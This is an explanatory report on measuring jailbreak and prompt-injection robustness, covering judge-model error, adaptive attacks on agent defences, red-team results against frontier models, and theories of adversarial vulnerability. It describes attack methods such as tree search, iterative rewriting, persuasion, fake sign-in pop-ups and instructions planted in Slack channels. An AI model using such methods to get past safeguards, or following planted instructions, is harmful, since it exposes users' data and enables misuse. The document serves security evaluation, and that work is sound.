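Researchers usually have a language model judge whether a reply is harmful, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. Let a be the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags and b the share of harmful ones that it misses. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of jailbreaks over long conversations, gives the effect on the results:

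reported rate = (1 − b) × true rate + a × (1 − true rate)

People checked 279 of the judge's decisions. The judge had flagged 15 of 157 harmless replies and missed 18 of 122 harmful ones, so its false positive rate (a) is 9.6% and its false negative rate (b) is 14.8%. At these rates, a model that never produced a harmful reply would appear to do so 9.6% of the time, and one that produced them 90% of the time would appear to do so 78% of the time. A judge like this can show that a defence fails badly, but it is nearly useless for comparing two very robust models.

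Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and a tester stops at the first flagged reply. Even if the model never produces a harmful reply, the tester has a 63% chance of recording a successful attack within 1,000 attempts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that real judges are much less accurate than that. The study used five methods to attack four open models, an automated judge to pick out replies that looked harmful, and people to label 6,642 of those replies. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, though it swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. Four other automated judges did little better than chance on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

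The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate. It makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to be wrong.

The coin-toss result applies only to replies that one judge had already called harmful. The sample left out plain refusals, which other judges would mostly classify correctly. Adversarial filtering distorts comparisons between models through the same kind of selection. The sample also excludes harmful replies that the first judge missed, so the correction can only lower an attack's measured success rate.

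A vote among several judges didn't solve the problem, since on some requests nearly all of them made the same wrong judgment. Collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first helped more. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised their accuracy to 70%, but a test restricted to easily judged harms may miss subtler ones.

An automated attacker can also learn to exploit the scoring. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against the StruQ defence, it found a trick that earned high scores but gave no evidence of how well the defence worked, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

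### The cost to harmless requests

A low attack success rate means little unless the model remains useful. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no added defence, but 39% with PIGuard, the hardest filter to get past.

Harmless requests that sound dangerous are a particular problem. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods probably wants to prevent theft. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested jailbreak detectors on requests like this. They had set the detectors to flag about 5% of ordinary requests. For some detectors, they also adapted the GCG attack to avoid detection, using full knowledge of the model and the detector. These are results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

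| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught | Adapted attacks caught | Ordinary requests flagged | Alarming but harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 4% | 3% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 4% | 9% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 5% | 32% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | Not tested | 4% | 55% |

SelfDefend did very well on ordinary attacks and requests, but it flagged more than half of the harmless requests that sounded alarming. HSF also did badly on these, while the performance of HiddenDetect and SaP hardly changed. Adding such requests to the detectors' training as examples of harmless text reduced false alarms for all five detectors, but four of them then caught fewer attacks. SaP's detection rate fell from 73% to 41%.

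The researchers also tested their own detector, which caught 76% of adapted attacks on this model and flagged 2% of the alarming requests. They designed the attack on it themselves, so someone with more interest in breaking it needs to confirm the result. The models tested are also small and several years old.

### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

One objection to these tests is that real attackers have limited time and money, so a defence that makes attacks take more of either may be worth having even if it can eventually be broken. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. They also accept that security can rest on the amount of computation an attack requires, but only where, as in cryptography, that amount is beyond any existing technology.

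The successful attacks needed few queries. When the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues worked, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. Most of its runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, a number that an ordinary person could send.

Even this budget could be hard to use, because a provider might suspend an account long before its hundredth suspicious request. But someone planning a prompt injection can practise on their own copy of an agent. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) adapted web pages to mislead an agent built on one small model. They then showed the successful pages to agents built on two other models, which they had not queried while adapting the pages. The pages worked 84% to 95% of the time, on average across defences.

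The objection is strongest against reports that give only the attack success rate at the largest budget. If a report plots success rate against budget, a bank and a hobbyist can each find the rate for the attackers they expect.

### Adaptive tests of defences for agents

In 2026, researchers began to build adaptive attacks into reusable tests. *AutoDojo* (2026) extends AgentDojo with an attacker that revises its planted instructions using another language model and a few queries. Of the ten defences it tested, five kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on an agent built on GPT-4o mini. The adaptive attacker got past four of those five, all except Progent, which controls an agent's actions with rules enforced outside the model.

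*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that Progent resisted an adaptive attack. The standard attack succeeded against it 4.2% of the time and the adaptive attack only 2.6%. An attacker who adapts can always go back to the standard attack, so a strong adaptive attack should succeed at least as often. The lower figure suggests that this one, a single template written by hand, was weak. With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed also fell from 47.5% to 20.8% on one set and from 56.3% to 28.5% on another, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

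Even so, Progent's success in both studies is a reason to expect more from rules outside the model than from another prompt or filter. A planted instruction may get a model to attempt something, but it can't change a fixed rule that forbids it. The program that checked replies for secrets worked on the same principle. Progent's protection is less complete than a fixed rule's, because it can use a language model to update its rules.

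Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested agents that use websites by showing them ordinary-looking pop-ups that led to a fake sign-in page, a request for permissions or an unwanted download. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and had ten rounds to revise a page. The researchers recorded separately whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, and completed the harmful action. An agent that opens a fake sign-in page and then leaves does far less damage than one that types in a password.

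After adaptation, the attacks achieved the harmful action about 92% of the time on average, for agents that saw only screenshots and for those that could also read a list of the page's elements. Most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages at least 87% of the time, however, so this average says little about adaptation. Its effect is clearest for the defences that had seemed to work:

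| Defence | What the agent could read | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshot and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshot only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screenshot only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshot and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |

DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, held up best for agents that could read the page's elements. But with those agents it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

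The researchers then retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. The attacks' success rate fell from around 90% to zero, but WARD flagged 39% to 77% of similar, harmless pop-ups, up from 1%. The test also used the same fixed attack pages that WARD had seen in training, so an attacker who adapted to the retrained detector might find new pages that it misses.

Tests of agents can also fail to distinguish between two kinds of protection. An agent that refuses a planted instruction to delete a company's files may have recognized the injection, or it may follow planted instructions in general but have refused this one because it is harmful. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), in which groups of AI agents share notes as they search for attacks, separates the two by planting harmless tasks. Because the agent has no harm-based reason to refuse these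 tasks, carrying one out shows that it failed to resist the injection.

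## How well do current frontier models hold up under sustained attack?

The leading models of 2026 resist most automated attacks, but persistent attackers still get forbidden answers from them. On the best-defended subjects, this can now take an expert hours instead of minutes. The evidence comes from outside researchers, a government institute and the developers. The developers' figures deserve more caution because outsiders can rarely check them.

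### Three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Nicola Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and the lab built HackAgent, the open-source program that ran the attacks. The lab is independent of Anthropic but has some interest in showing that its tool works.

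The paper's second version, from September 2026, added Fable 5.1 and replaced the panel of three judge models with a panel of five. One of the original three had confirmed 99% to 100% of the apparent successes it was given, so the panel was little stricter than a single judge. A few passages in the second version still contain older numbers, so the figures below come from the updated results unless noted.

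An attacker model without safety training tried to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. It used four families of attack:

- In a tree search, the attacker writes several versions of a request, drops the weakest and develops the rest, for up to three rounds.
- In repeated rewriting, it revises a request after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams.
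- In persuasion, it rewords the request once and gets no second try.
- Static disguises change the form or framing of a request in one of six fixed ways, whatever the target.

A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five judge models from five companies then assessed every flagged reply, and Franco counted a reply as a success only if at least four judges rated it harmful.

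| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

These are shares of all attempts, so they include any requests that a model would have answered without an attack. Repeated rewriting covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories of harm for Opus 4.8, and 27 for Fable 5 because a software bug stopped the run. The last row is the best comparison of all three models because each faced the same requests under both attacks.

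The static disguises almost never worked. Franco tried all six on every request, for 46,956 attempts per model, and only 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. The success rate per attempt slightly understates the risk, because a real attacker can try all six on the same request. But even if every success was on a different request, the disguises worked on only 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8, compared with 8.5% for tree search.

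Tree search and repeated rewriting, which both adapt to the model's replies, account for 76% of the confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5. But against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive message worked almost as often as a full search.

Adaptation may also matter less than these shares suggest. Roughly half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came in its first round, and in this kind of search the attacker normally writes its first prompts before seeing any reply. Those successes may be due more to good rewording than to learning from refusals. These counts seem to be among the older numbers, since their totals don't match the main table.

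The true rates are probably higher than the reported ones. The panel saw only the replies that the scoring model had flagged, so it could reject false alarms but couldn't find successes that the scoring model had missed. False alarms could also end an attack too soon, because repeated rewriting stopped at the first apparent success. Against Opus 4.8, about half of the 4,346 attempts at repeated rewriting produced a flagged reply, and the panel confirmed only 15.5% of these. An attacker with a better scoring model could have continued the attempts that false alarms ended.

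### Is the newest model the least robust?

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is well supported. Both models faced the same attacker, and Fable 5 had a lower rate of harmful replies whether Franco required one judge or all five to call a reply harmful.

The decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain because the attacker changed too. A newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, replacing an older one with 32 billion. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of all attacks about equally, whereas persuasion's rate rose 18-fold and tree search's less than doubled. But a persuasion attack is a single message that the attacker can't correct, so its success could depend more on how well the attacker writes. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would help settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so.

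Whether Fable 5.1 is less robust than Opus 4.8 also depends on how many of the five judges must vote that a reply is harmful. When one or two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 had the slightly higher rate. Gemini 3.8 Flash called only 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four judges called 58% to 67% of them harmful, so a reply usually needed all four of their votes to meet a four-vote threshold.

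None of the three models was the most robust on every subject. Under tree search and persuasion combined, attacks about cybersecurity succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies in 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, at 21.7%. Fable 5.1 improved on its predecessor in child safety, where tree search succeeded on 5.5% of requests, down from 10.2%. An update can evidently fix one weakness while another gets worse, as Liu and colleagues had found with GPT-3.5.

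Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from not answering at all. It returned an empty reply in 43.9% of these attempts, compared with 23.6% for Fable 5.1 and 9.0% for Opus 4.8. The gaps change when Franco leaves out the empty replies:

| Attack, empty replies left out | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Franco concludes that tree search works about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 once they reply, and that the real difference between the three models is how well they resist persuasion. But an empty reply still protects people. Franco didn't measure how many harmless requests Fable 5 also leaves unanswered. It is unclear what produced the empty replies, but a filter around the model could be responsible for some of them, since a model that refuses usually writes something.

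### Ten models in longer conversations

Success rates were much higher in Young's December 2025 study, which found no link between model size and robustness. For each of the 100 requests, the attacker could run up to six conversations of up to five turns each, stopping at the first success.

| Model | Successful attacks out of 100 | Queries to the model per success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 1 |
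| Gemma 3 12B | 100 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99 | 7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99 | 24 |
| Kimi K2 | 97 | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 103 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73 | 109 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55 | 77 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42 | 67 |

The last column shows the total number of queries sent to a model, including those in failed attacks, divided by the number of successes. By this measure the GPT-OSS models were the hardest to attack, even though more of the attacks on them worked. The attacker drops conversations that seem unpromising, and it sent an average of 28 queries per request to Kimi K2 Thinking, compared with 80 to each GPT-OSS model. Kimi K2 Thinking's low attack success rate may therefore be partly due to the attacker stopping sooner.

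Young attributes the gap between the two Kimi models, 97% and 42%, to extended reasoning, since the models have the same design and size. Zaremba and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when they varied a single model's reasoning effort. But 55 percentage points is a lot to attribute to reasoning alone, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking as a separate model with further training, which could explain some of the difference.

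The rates are probably somewhat too high. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, was the main judge and was one of the ten targets. A second judge disagreed with it on 106 of 500 sampled conversations, and in 74 of those only DeepSeek rated the conversation harmful. The study also didn't include the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Young spent about $2,400 on the whole study, or less than $3 per successful attack, which shows how cheaply many other models can be attacked.

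### How long do experts need?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with AI companies to test their products. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said its red-teamers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system they had tested. The answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

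The time needed to break a system's safeguards had grown, at least for requests about biological misuse, which companies defend more heavily than most subjects. An expert broke one leading system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. In a test six months later, another system took more than seven hours to break and required a new method. That is roughly 40 times as long, but one test on each of two systems can't establish a trend for the whole industry.

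Progress has also been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies also reported that models with published parameters were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who runs an open model can easily remove its tendency to refuse and switch off any filters.

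OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.5 has failed too. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026).

### Is the model improving, or the filters around it?

A company can train its model to refuse harmful requests, or it can add separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. AISI links the progress against biological misuse to both, and to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours therefore doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

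AISI found little relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and it attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into their defences. Some filters cover only one kind of misuse, which probably explains much of the gap between five hours and 10 minutes in Davies's example.

One OpenAI result seems to measure mainly the model itself, rather than the filters around it. For GPT-5.6, the company strengthened its filters, including classifiers that read the model's internal activity. For GPT-6 Astra, it also put more work into the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain, but OpenAI chose the attacks and ran the test itself.

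OpenAI also claims in its system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. It tested Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and with its newest automated red-teaming programs. The new attacks are better evidence because OpenAI may have specifically fixed the weaknesses that the old ones exploited. OpenAI adds in its safety overview that Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones, which would mean the gain didn't come simply from refusing more of everything.

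These results concern jailbreaks. Prompt injections still often worked on GPT-5.6-Terra in the test by Yin and colleagues.

Combining a model's refusals with a filter can help a lot if they fail on different inputs. If a model refuses 91.5% of attacks and a filter catches 90% of the rest, only 0.85% succeed. But the filter will catch fewer if the wording that gets past the model also gets past the filter. AISI points out that a filter can also fail where the model doesn't. If the filter runs on a weaker model, an attacker may be able to converse with the main model in a language the filter doesn't understand.

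Franco's study didn't model a finished product's filters and monitoring, which could make the attacks less successful in practice. AISI's tests of complete systems better show what a customer could get, but they show less about the model itself.

### Why a longer time to failure is a real improvement

A longer time to failure matters because most attackers give up at some point. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to succeed in any minute of work, and that success takes m hours on average. Then

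chance of success within t hours = 1 − e^(−t/m)

An attacker who gives up after an hour succeeds 99.8% of the time against a system that takes 10 minutes to break on average, but only 13% of the time against one that takes seven hours. An attacker with 40 hours almost always breaks either system, so the longer average time stops most casual attackers but not determined ones. AISI expects novices to need far longer than its experts did, so the protection against ordinary users is probably greater than this example suggests.

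A slower attack also gives the company more time to suspend the account. More broadly, AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable systems delay when dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available. Governments and others can use that time to prepare.

This protection can disappear quickly once someone shares a working method. The system that fell in 10 minutes did so because the expert could use a publicly known weakness. A company can fix the weakness in a model it hosts, but not in copies that other people have downloaded.

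In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, expert time may become a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak, and the cost of computation may matter more.

### Why rates from different studies can't be ranked together

Such a ranking can mislead when the tests differ in difficulty. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, an older test that the company retired in January 2025, gave models 1,000 harmful prompts written by people. It was much easier than the test the Fable models faced, because the red-teamers wrote most of the prompts without targeting any particular model and never revised them after a refusal. GPT-4o gave seriously harmful replies to 67 prompts (6.7%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 8 (0.8%). Set beside Franco's results, these figures would make GPT-4o look more robust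 than Fable 5.1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro more robust than Fable 5.

The studies also count different things:

| Test | What the attacker could do | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco | Up to three rounds of search, or one persuasive message | At least four of five judge models call the reply harmful | 2.7% to 8.2% of attempts |
| Young | Up to six conversations of five turns | One judge model gives the reply the highest harm score | 42% to 100% of requests |
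| AISI | Hours of expert work | One method works across many requests | Every system tested |
| OpenAI | Its own set of cyber jailbreaks | The model doesn't refuse | 8.5% for Astra, 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Scale AI | One prompt written in advance | Three specialists agree that the reply is highly harmful | 0.8% to 6.7% of prompts |

The tests also use different requests. Franco's include requests for legal and financial advice, which a model may often be right to give, while OpenAI's concern only cyber misuse. No named model appears in more than one of these tests, so we can't use a single model's scores to estimate roughly how much harder one test is than another.

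## Why do crafted misleading queries keep working?

Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations for why people can still find inputs that fool capable models, and each probably accounts for some of the failures. Much of the theory comes from image classifiers, and few experiments have checked whether it also applies to readable questions.

### Average error and the attacker's search

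Ordinary training lowers a model's average error, but an attacker needs only one version of a question that the model gets wrong. Adversarial training targets the worst case, but it works only if the developer knows which changes an attacker might make. Zaremba and colleagues consider this requirement a more fundamental problem than the method's cost. A developer may be able to tell whether a given rewording changes the correct answer, but can't check every possible rewording in advance. So developers train against the attacks they know, and attackers keep finding others.

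A text can be changed in a huge number of ways while staying readable. Suppose a distractor has ten places where a writer could choose among ten suitable words. It then has 10 billion possible versions. If a model fails on one version in a million, 10,000 versions fool it, but a tester who tries 1,000 at random has a 0.1% chance of finding one.

The best evidence for this explanation is that defences often fail when the attack changes slightly. Jia and Liang's retrained reading system and Howe and colleagues' classifiers lost most of their protection when the added text moved to the beginning.

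But this doesn't explain why attackers find failures so quickly. If one query in a million caused a failure, random search would take a million tries on average, whereas the successful searches by Nasr and colleagues took a median of 13 to 110 queries. Failures must be far more common than one in a million, or follow patterns that an attacker can learn.

### Patterns that predict well but mislead

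*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples exploit patterns that models learn from their training data. An image classifier trained only for accuracy uses anything that predicts the label, including details that people can't see. An attacker can make it err by changing those details without changing what the picture shows.

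They define a feature as a function f that gives a number for each input x, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if, for some γ above zero,

average of [ min over allowed changes δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Suppose f is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 80% of the time. The first average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so f is useful. If an attacker can make f disagree with the label on every input, the second average is −1, and a model that relies on f alone gets every input wrong.

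One of their experiments used small photographs in ten classes. They took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it slightly so that an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat, and relabelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, choosing the new labels at random, so the labels looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained on these pictures still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It must have learned from the slight alterations, so those alterations contained real information that a classifier can use to recognise cats.

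In another experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained model used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust classifier. When they instead kept mainly the features that an ordinary model used, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results suggest that the training data is part of the cause.

This would also explain why attacks transfer. Two models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so an alteration that fools one often fools the other.

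Something similar could happen with text. School word problems rarely include unneeded numbers, so a model that learned to use every number would usually be right, but it would wrongly subtract the rye loaves from the bakery's total. Questions worded like riddles usually have a trick, and models often answered as if the trick were still there after researchers had removed it. This is only an analogy, because Ilyas and colleagues tested changes to images that people could barely see, whereas anyone can read the remark about rye.

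Other researchers dispute how much the theory explains, even for images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful. If they are, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points to adversarial examples that don't use these features and calls them "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of parameters. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that such examples exist.

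As a defence, better training data could remove a misleading pattern from many models at once, but it might do nothing about a flaw specific to one model. Jia and Liang's meaningless strings seem to exploit that second kind of flaw, because they worked much better on the system they were tuned to than on others. Their readable distractors also worked well on other systems, which suggests that they exploit a shared pattern.

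### Does a robust model need far more parameters?

A model may also be too small to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that fits its data closely must have a sensitivity of at least about

(ε ÷ σ) × √(nd ÷ p)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The symbols mean the following:

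- Sensitivity, or the Lipschitz constant, is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input.
- n is the number of training examples, d is how many numbers describe each input, and p is the number of parameters.
- σ² is the noise in the labels, meaning the average squared error that would remain even with the best possible predictions.
- ε is how far the model's average squared error on the training data falls below σ².

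A standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each. With 60,000 parameters, about enough to fit the labels, the square root of (images × pixels ÷ parameters) is 28. Reducing it to 1 takes 47 million parameters, 784 times as many. A smooth fit can therefore need d times as many parameters as an accurate one, where d is the number of pixels per image.

The proof is a counting argument. If inputs are spread out in the way the theorem assumes, a function with low sensitivity L gives nearly the same output almost everywhere, so its chance of matching n random labels of +1 or −1 is at most about e^(−nd/L²). The number of meaningfully different functions that a model with p parameters can represent grows roughly as e^p. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

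The theorem makes three main assumptions. The output must vary smoothly with the parameters, and the parameters can't be extremely large. The labels must contain some noise. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them stays close to its average with high probability. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, but real images may not.

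Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the digit experiments of Mądry and colleagues. In those experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives a minimum of roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. This range only partly overlaps with the experimental one, and they call the comparison highly speculative. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, similar reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times more than the robustly trained networks of the time had.

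The main objection is that the result depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and proves a weaker bound of order √(n ÷ p), so a number of parameters proportional to n might be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026), which reviews this line of work, also mentions a bound of order n^(1/d) for general bounded data. For the digit figures, this bound is about 1.01, which hardly restricts a model.

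The law may not apply to large language models either. It concerns models that fit their training data more closely than the noise should allow, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training before that point could avoid its conclusion. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, or 250 per parameter, so it can't have memorized most of those tokens.

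Even where the law holds, it gives only a minimum size for robustness, and a model of that size may still not be robust. This is consistent with the finding by Howe and colleagues that increasing size alone doesn't reliably improve robustness.

### Can some prompt elicit any behavior?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved source of text. They assume that the ill-behaved source has a weight α above zero before any prompt, and that its sentences are recognizably different from the other's, by at least β per sentence on average. They score behavior from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that, whatever the prompt, the ill-behaved source's average score is never above some negative number γ.

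They prove that some prompt will then bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, and that the prompt needs a length in sentences of only

[ ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 ] ÷ β

The prompt consists of sentences typical of the ill-behaved source. Each one is evidence that the text comes from that source, so the model gives the source more weight in its continuation. With β = 5, each sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved source by about 148. If its starting weight α is one in a million, three such sentences raise that weight to about 77%.

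For ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences, so four are enough. If training makes the ill-behaved source a million times rarer, so that α is one in a trillion, seven sentences are enough. This may explain why safety training that makes bad behavior very rare in normal use can still fail against a short prompt.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, generated sentences with it, and gave these to the original model as a prompt. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, as they had estimated. Adding instructions to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

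They also found that β was about five times smaller in a version of the model without safety training. They conjecture that safety training lowers α but raises β, which would make bad behavior rarer by default but easier to trigger on purpose.

The theorem gives the length of a successful prompt but not how hard it is to find one. A four-sentence prompt could take two queries to find or two billion. The researchers found their prompt easily because they could fine-tune a copy of the model to write it, which an outsider can't do with a closed chatbot. The theorem also doesn't cover a separate filter that withholds bad replies, or show that the elicited text would be accurate enough to help someone do harm.

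The assumption that the model behaves as a mixture is also open to doubt. Almost any language model gives every possible sentence some tiny probability, but that alone doesn't mean a longer prompt can always make a bad reply likely, because the prompt has to keep adding evidence. When Hu and colleagues studied repeated assertions, additional copies eventually made almost no difference. Wolf and colleagues list more realistic assumptions about the mixture as future work.

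### Unclear rules

Some jailbreaks work because it is unclear whether the rules forbid the request. For example, when Zaremba and colleagues had a language model reword forbidden requests, it often produced a wording that the rules arguably allowed.

More training on the same rules won't fix the problem of misleading queries, because someone has to decide what the rules should be. Stricter rules would block more of these queries but also more harmless ones, so a developer may reasonably choose to let some misleading queries through.

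The same can happen with ordinary questions, such as the one about loaves that customers returned for a refund. But unclear rules can't explain most of the failures. 47 + 38 has only one right answer, and a model that outputs a keyword planted in a web page has plainly not done what its user asked.

### Who keeps looking, and why

People also keep finding misleading queries because many have a reason to look for them. Some want forbidden information or access to someone else's data. Security testers want to find weaknesses before attackers do. In 2024, according to Zaremba and colleagues, the security company PromptArmor showed that instructions planted in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant reveal data from private ones. Researchers have a reason to look too, because they can publish an attack that breaks a well-known defence. Howe and colleagues add that more capable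 models are more attractive targets, so the effort spent on attacks may grow as models become more capable.

A test that every model passes can't show which model is better, so test makers use adversarial filtering or write harder questions. Each new test therefore starts with low scores, even if models have improved a lot.

When enough people look for failures, even a very low failure rate produces a steady supply of examples. A chatbot that answered 100 million questions a day and failed badly on one in 10 million would do so ten times a day. People share the prompts that work and forget the rest, so the published examples are weak evidence of how often a typical attempt succeeds.

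A deliberate search can find weaknesses that go unexploited in ordinary use. Researchers found two serious weaknesses in the Go program KataGo by training other programs to beat it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo to practise and analyse games since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting either weakness.

Incentives explain why someone finds the failures, but not why models have them. Searching can also make failures rarer if people report what they find to the developer.

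### Does ability bring robustness? The case of Go

Go is a good test of whether these failures disappear as models become more able, because the best programs play far better than any human. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. An attacker can make only legal moves, and the program was trained specifically to beat opponents who are trying to win.

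In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an opposing program on games against a fixed copy of it. The opposing program could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computation used for KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. Because these wins could be seen as a technicality, the researchers added a rule to KataGo that prevented premature passes. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

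They trained another attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Against the original KataGo, the attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans. The attacker won 82% at 1 million positions per move and 72% at 10 million, a setting that takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so either could be off by more than ten percentage points.

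The attacker was a terrible Go player that lost to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a newer version set to do little searching. After further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against that version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

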